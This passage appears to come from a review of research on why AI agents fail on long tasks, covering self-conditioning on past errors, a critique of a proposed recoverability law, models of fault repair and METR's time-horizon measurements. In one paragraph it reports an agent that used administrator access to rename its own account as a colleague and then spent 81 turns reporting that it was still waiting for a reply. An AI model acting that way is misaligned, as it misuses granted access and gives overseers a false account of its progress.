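A falling hazard doesn't show that agents become safer as they work, either. In the earlier example, half the tasks have a 1% risk of failure per step and half have a 3% risk. Almost nine in ten of the runs that survive to step 100 are on the 1% tasks, so the average hazard falls from 2% to 1.2% even though no run has become safer.

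These curves also measure length in human time, and an agent may take few or many steps to do an hour of human work. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead count the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, and they lengthen tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining tasks together. In more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks, planning and memory errors came to dominate the failures as tasks grew longer. If each kind of failure had its own constant hazard, the mix would stay the same at every length. However, a failed run can carry several labels, so longer runs also have more chances to collect them.

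### Errors placed in a model's history

Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier errors make later ones more likely. A curve of success against length can't show this, so they varied the errors while holding the length fixed. Their task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives one word, looks up its value and adds it to a running total.

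All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by whether the model added the right value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. One mistake therefore didn't make every later turn count as wrong, whereas it did under the first scoring rule that Noorain and colleagues used. Accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on. The length of the history or the errors in it could have caused the decline.

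To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If $A(t, e)$ is the accuracy at turn $t$ when a share $e$ of the earlier answers is wrong, then

$$\text{effect of length} = A(1, 0) - A(100, 0)$$

$$\text{effect of past errors} = A(100, 0) - A(100, e)$$

The history is equally long in both terms of the second line, so only the errors can account for the difference. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even after an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning. They plot the accuracies at turn 100 but don't give the values, so the size of the drop is known only approximately.

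Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too became less accurate as the share of errors in it grew. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a series of wrong answers is most likely to be followed by another wrong answer.

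The scoring is unlikely to have caused much of this drop. A model that noticed the errors and gave the true total would lose the point, because the true total doesn't follow from the wrong one before it. But without written reasoning, even the largest models couldn't reliably add more than about six values in one turn, so they could hardly have recomputed a sum of 100 values.

Models that reason at length before answering behaved differently. With thinking enabled, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history in which every answer was wrong as after a history of correct answers. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the text, or the test software may have protected them by deleting their earlier reasoning from the history. The researchers also report that these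 models don't refer back to earlier answers, which is puzzling because a model needs at least the latest total to make an update that scores as correct.

Asking a model to reason step by step didn't remove the effect, and neither did telling it to recheck the total at every turn. Rechecking helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, and a shorter window helped more. But the running total summarises everything that matters in this task, whereas an agent ordering chairs would lose the earlier note giving the figure of 14.

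Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning. In one of these failures, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. An agent might also do that because the task is too hard for it, so these percentages don't establish that earlier errors caused later ones.

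Two of the 2026 experiments on agents are relevant to the same effect, though their designs differ. Huang and colleagues found that coding agents did better after a change when their history no longer included the old dialogue, and Bu and colleagues found that desktop agents recovered less often with each further step after an error. Neither experiment varied the share of errors in the history while keeping its length fixed. An experimenter could do this by correcting some of the recorded mistakes before an agent takes over, but mistakes also change files and web pages, so the environment would have to be corrected to match the history.

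### The claim that early steps dominate

In *Recoverability Has a Law*, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026) propose a formula that predicts how well an agent recovers from failed tool calls. They argue that recovery in the early steps largely determines what happens later. Such a law would link the timing of single faults to the success of whole runs.

Their recovery rate, $RR$, is the share of complete runs that succeed. An efficiency score lowers it according to $C$, the run's token cost as a share of the most expensive run:

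$$ES = \frac{RR}{1 + 0.5\,C}$$

Regret is the loss under one recovery method minus the loss under the best method. The loss is the sum of unresolved tool failures and token costs, with each step weighted 0.9 times as much as the one before. The proposed law predicts that regret is about $10\,(1 - ES)$.

The table shows this prediction for five methods, from no special recovery method (Vanilla) to FORTIFY, which Vuddanti and Chittiprolu built for the study. The last three columns come from their timing results and show a recovery score in percent, reduced by a penalty for the share of steps spent on corrective calls.

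| Method | $ES$ | Predicted regret | Reported regret | Score at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.312 | 6.88 | 7.17 | 34.8 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| ToolBench | 0.504 | 4.96 | 5.02 | 56.2 | 49.8 | 8.2 |
| ToolReflect | 0.577 | 4.23 | 4.31 | 62.5 | 71.3 | 31.6 |
| CRITIC | 0.661 | 3.39 | 3.45 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 49.1 |
| FORTIFY | 0.814 | 1.86 | 1.87 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 59.5 |

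The predictions are within 5% of the reported values, but the reported values conflict with the definition of regret. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu measure regret against the best method they tested, so that method must have a regret of zero, yet the lowest regret in the table is FORTIFY's 1.87. If FORTIFY is the reference, the other four regrets each fall by 1.87, and the predictions for them are off by 23 to 53%. The formula would still roughly predict the differences between methods, but not their absolute regrets.

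A close relationship between the efficiency score and the loss is also partly built in, because both combine failures with token use and come from the same runs. The derivation multiplies $1 - ES$ by an unknown constant, which Vuddanti and Chittiprolu absorb into the normalisation without estimating. The theory therefore supports a linear relationship but doesn't determine its slope.

The evidence on timing is weaker still. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu call steps 1 to 6 "recovery depths" in an appendix but don't define them further. A depth might be a position in the run, the number of repair attempts so far or the number of failures in a row. None of their tests plants the same fault at different positions, so the scores don't measure how much harm an early fault does compared with a late one.

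Methods that score higher at step 1 mostly still score higher at step 6, which Vuddanti and Chittiprolu take as evidence that early recovery prevents later failures. But a method that is better at every step would produce the same pattern. The loss also gives early steps more weight, counting a failure at the sixth step only 59% as much as the same failure at the first. The data support an association between efficiency and recovery across five methods and four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, but not a law about timing.

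### From one fault to a whole run

The results on single faults can still help to estimate the success of a long run if we know how often faults occur. Suppose a run has 100 steps, each with a 3% chance of a fault, and succeeds only if the agent repairs every one. If the agent repairs each fault with probability $\rho$, the run succeeds with probability

$$\left[1 - 0.03\,(1 - \rho)\right]^{100}$$

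Without any repair, this is about 5%. If the agent repairs 80% of its faults wherever they occur, it is 55%.

Now suppose the 80% chance of repair applies only to faults the agent discovers at once, and the chance falls to 40% for faults that stay hidden for ten steps. These rates are invented, but the replay experiments give reason to expect that older faults are less likely to be repaired.

| Faults that stay hidden | Average chance of repair | Success of the run |
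|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 55% |
| Half | 60% | 30% |
| All | 40% | 16% |

A hidden fault in the last ten steps would not surface before the run ended. If half of all faults are hidden, counting these late faults as unrepaired lowers success only from 30% to 28%. The poor recovery from faults at the very end that stands out in short maths solutions would therefore matter much less in a run of this length.

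A more general version lets both the fault rate and the chance of repair change during the run:

$$P(\text{success}) \approx \prod_{t=1}^{N}\left[1 - q_t(1 - \rho_t)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \sum_d g_t(d)\,R(t, d)$$

Here $q_t$ is the chance of a fault at step $t$, $g_t(d)$ is the chance that the agent discovers it $d$ steps later, and $R(t, d)$ is the chance of repair after that delay. A curve showing how much harm a fault does at each position, like the one from the phone tasks, helps estimate how $\rho_t$ changes over the run. A curve by takeover depth, like the ones from the desktop tasks, helps estimate how $R$ changes with $d$. Neither kind of experiment provides $q_t$. The experimenter also chooses the takeover depth, which replaces the natural delay that $g_t$ describes.

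A position curve isn't enough to predict how often runs succeed, because the same curve can give different success rates depending on when faults occur. Suppose an agent repairs 80% of faults in the first half of a run and 40% in the second, with three faults expected in all. The run succeeds 45% of the time if five in six faults come in the first half, but only 20% of the time if five in six come in the second.

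A takeover-depth curve is similarly limited because it doesn't show how often faults occur or how long they stay hidden. With the same repair rates of 80% at once and 40% after ten steps, the run succeeds 43% of the time if a fifth of the faults stay hidden for ten steps and 21% if four-fifths do. Recordings of ordinary runs could supply the fault rates and delays, but only if annotators mark errors in successful runs as well as failed ones.

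The estimate also depends on which recovery figure goes into the formula. In the phone tasks, the error itself ruined only about a sixth of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Using that figure gives a 100-step run a 60% chance of success. Agents succeeded in 33.8% of runs started after the error, and using that as the chance of repair would lower the estimate to 13%. But most of the failures in those runs would have happened even without the recorded error, so a formula that counts every fault separately would count them twice. Neither estimate is a forecast, because phone tasks are much shorter than 100 steps and Lim and colleagues kept only recoverable errors.

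Repair also makes a run longer. Wang and colleagues note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Suppose every fault adds ten steps, each with the same 3% risk of another fault. A 100-step task then takes about 143 steps on average. If 80% of faults are repaired, the extra steps lower the task's chance of success from 55% to about 46%.

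Self-conditioning lowers success only modestly here, because many of the errors it adds occur in runs that the original fault would have ruined anyway. In the case where half of the faults stay hidden, success falls from 30% to about 28% if each hidden fault adds 3 percentage points to the fault rate until the agent discovers it. If each adds 12 points, success falls to about 23%. The effect would be larger if faults stayed hidden for longer. It would also be larger if the task gave partial credit, because the score would then depend on the number of errors as well as whether any remained.

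### Steady decline or sudden derailment

*The Horizon Gap* argues that the evidence suggests a run either stays intact or goes badly wrong. The product formula instead predicts a smooth decline in success as runs get longer. The paper's main example is Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of mistaken behaviour and rarely recovered. The timing of these breakdowns showed no clear relationship to when the context window filled up.

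Two of the surveyed studies of coding agents are also evidence against a constant, memoryless hazard. One found warning signs before failures, and the other found that failures cluster at a particular stage of the work. An agent that shows those signs or is near that stage is more likely to fail.

Wang and colleagues describe a run of this kind in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Including those turns in $N$ in a $p^N$ model would treat them as 81 separate risks, but the run could probably no longer recover by the time most of them began.

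A split between intact and derailed runs can still produce a smooth average. If every run has a 1% chance of derailing at each step and never recovers, each run is always either intact or derailed, but the share of runs still intact after $N$ steps is $0.99^N$. The accounts differ in whether all runs share the same risk. Suppose half of all runs succeed at some length. At twice that length, a quarter would succeed if every run had the same constant risk per step, but half would still succeed if half of the runs derailed early and the rest were safe.

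The falling hazard that Hamilton measured is consistent with either a mixture of safe and fragile runs or a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Repeating the same long task many times with the same agent, and recording when each run derails, would separate these explanations. If the hazard still fell, the cause would have to be differences between runs or a real change in risk as the work went on. Vending-Bench is useful here because it scores runs by money instead of pass or fail. If small errors gradually lowered every run's score, most scores would lie near the middle, so a wide spread with a group of very poor runs is evidence of more abrupt failures.

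An average recovery rate of 20% on a takeover-depth curve could mean that each case has a one-in-five chance of recovery, or that the agent always repairs a fifth of the cases and never repairs the rest. Retrying from the same state would help in the first situation but not in the second. Restarting the agent repeatedly from each state, as Shen and colleagues did, can show which situation applies.

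### What longer task horizons leave open

In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, meaning the agent would be expected to complete half of the tasks that take a skilled human that long. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Agents evidently complete much longer tasks than a high rate of unrepaired errors would allow. But a run with no mistakes and a run with ten repaired mistakes both count equally as successes in measuring the horizon. In the worked example, the 50% horizon is about 57 steps with a 3% fault rate and 60% repair. Halving the fault rate doubles the horizon to about 115 steps, and so does raising repair to 80%. An agent could therefore reach a long horizon without getting better at recovering from its faults.

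A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to how long an agent can work with very few failures. If the horizon is exactly 16 hours and the hazard is constant, the agent would reach 99% success only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. With a falling hazard and $\kappa = 0.75$, that limit would be about three minutes. Both figures are extrapolations far from the point METR measured.

To find out whether better recovery has contributed to longer horizons, an experimenter could give successive models the same tasks, plant the same faults at the same points, and compare how often each fault ruins a run that would otherwise have succeeded. If that rate stayed constant while horizons grew, the growth would have come mainly from models making fewer mistakes.
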